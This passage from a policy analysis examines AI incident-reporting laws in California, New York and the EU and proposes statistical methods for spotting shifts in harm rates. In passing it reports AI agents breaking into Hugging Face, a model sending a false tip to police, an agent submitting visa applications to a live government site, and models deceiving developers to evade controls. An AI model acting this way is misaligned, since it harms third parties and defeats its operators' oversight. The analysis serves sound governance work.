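Some harms never appear as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of severe mental-health problems such as psychosis or mania. A trigger based on the presence of such harm would always be on. They propose responding instead to "an abnormal change in its rate, severity, or distribution", which is close to the definition of a regime shift. Banks already monitor fraud this way, by comparing losses with a limit set in advance.

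Acting before the evidence is conclusive requires standard categories of harm, continuous data from developers and agreed limits. A limit based only on the previous year can miss steady growth. If the limit is a 20% rise over the previous year, harm that grows by 15% a year will double in five years without ever triggering a response. Also comparing each year with a fixed starting year would catch this.

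### What the reporting laws collect

Laws that require companies to report incidents could supply much of the missing data. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for the most advanced models, and the EU has its own rules. To test for a change in risk, analysts would need the reports to include near misses, exposure and the dates of events, and to use the same definitions over time.

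**Near misses.** California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most categories of incident require actual harm. One covers catastrophes, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

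The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm in nearly every category. OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. Catastrophes alone are far too rare to reveal a trend, yet as of April 2026, Gomez and colleagues knew of no binding AI rule anywhere that required companies to report near misses.

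*California SB 53* (2025) requires an incident report to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not how much people used the model. GovAI's seven recommendations would add near misses, incidents during training and testing, and better preservation of data, but not usage figures. Regulators would then learn much more about why incidents happen but still could not calculate the rate of incidents relative to use.

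Incident records should give the dates when an incident occurred, when it was detected, and when the affected party was notified. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A chart based on notification dates would put the incident in October, although it happened in July.

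**Stable definitions.** New York's RAISE Act created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents, but *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) warns that no standards exist for what an incident report should contain. California's definition may soon change. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November to expand incident reporting and give the state power to order an emergency shutdown, though these are still proposals.

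The US government has also defined a "control incident", in voluntary guidelines from NIST, NSA and CISA titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer notes that the guidelines define near misses separately and create channels for reporting them. The guidelines don't specify what counts as significant or how to count repeated actions. Between May and August, another Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website when it should have used a practice form. One company might report this as a single incident and another as 20.

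Outsiders may see little of this data. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests. The state will publish summaries instead, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to its official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A monthly count for each type of incident would be much more useful than a yearly total and need not reveal trade secrets.

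### Better records and independent reports

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes records that would help investigators find out why an agent failed. Developers would keep logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. Some of this would go into the incident report, and investigators could request the rest. The paper sorts the causes of failure into three groups: the system itself (such as its training), its circumstances (such as a web page with malicious instructions) and errors in its reasoning (such as misunderstanding a request).

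Counting incidents by cause can show what has changed. Suppose incidents rose from 40 to 80 while agent use stayed the same. If those caused by malicious web pages rose from 10 to 50 and all others stayed at 30, attackers have probably become more active or more skilled, and retraining the agents to make fewer ordinary mistakes would not help much.

Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew about it could also help someone sue the company. GovAI suggests testing a "safe harbor", which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly. The protection would have to be narrow enough that a company could not escape responsibility for recklessness by reporting it.

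Matias and Zhang also want reports that don't depend on the developer. New York's law identifies the most advanced models by the money and computing power used to train them, so it can miss a capable agent built on a smaller model. Developers often can't see what happens to a model once people download it. Matias and Zhang therefore recommend collecting reports from every company that helps supply or run an agent, making it easier to report, and requiring reporters to declare conflicts of interest. California already accepts reports from the public. Independent reports would have their own biases, including stimulated reporting, but analysts could compare them with the developers' reports.

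### Repairing the break in the data

Each of these improvements would make the number of recorded incidents jump. Suppose a database records 10 incidents a month from news reports. A new law then requires companies to report incidents, and once the database adds their reports, it records 40 a month. Nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from more incidents happening and how much from more being reported.

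Analysts can answer this by counting incidents under both the old and new methods for a time, as the CDC did with AIDS cases when the definition changed. Suppose that in the first year after the law, the database records 480 incidents, of which 132 would have qualified under the old method. That is 11 a month, so under a consistent definition the count has risen by 10% rather than 300%. To compare earlier years with the new series, analysts can multiply the old counts by 480/132, or about 3.6.

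The overlap has to last long enough to estimate this factor well. With a full year of data, its 95% interval runs from about 3.2 to 4.2. With one month, in which 11 of 40 incidents met the old definition, the interval runs from about 2.3 to 6.2, and analysts could miss a real doubling of risk. Journalists already report most deaths but few minor errors, so the factor will differ between types of incident, and analysts should calculate it separately for each.

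The old series can become contaminated during the overlap, because journalists will write about incidents they learned of only through the new law. The database should record how each incident first became public and exclude those first disclosed through the law from the old count. Legislators could also phase in the reporting duty by randomly choosing half of the companies to start six months after the others. If recorded incidents rise only among the companies that must report, the law probably caused the increase. If news reports about both groups rise together, something else has changed.

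California has no earlier series of mandatory reports to match, but if it later widens its definition of an incident, each new report could include a box stating whether the incident would have qualified under the 2026 rules.
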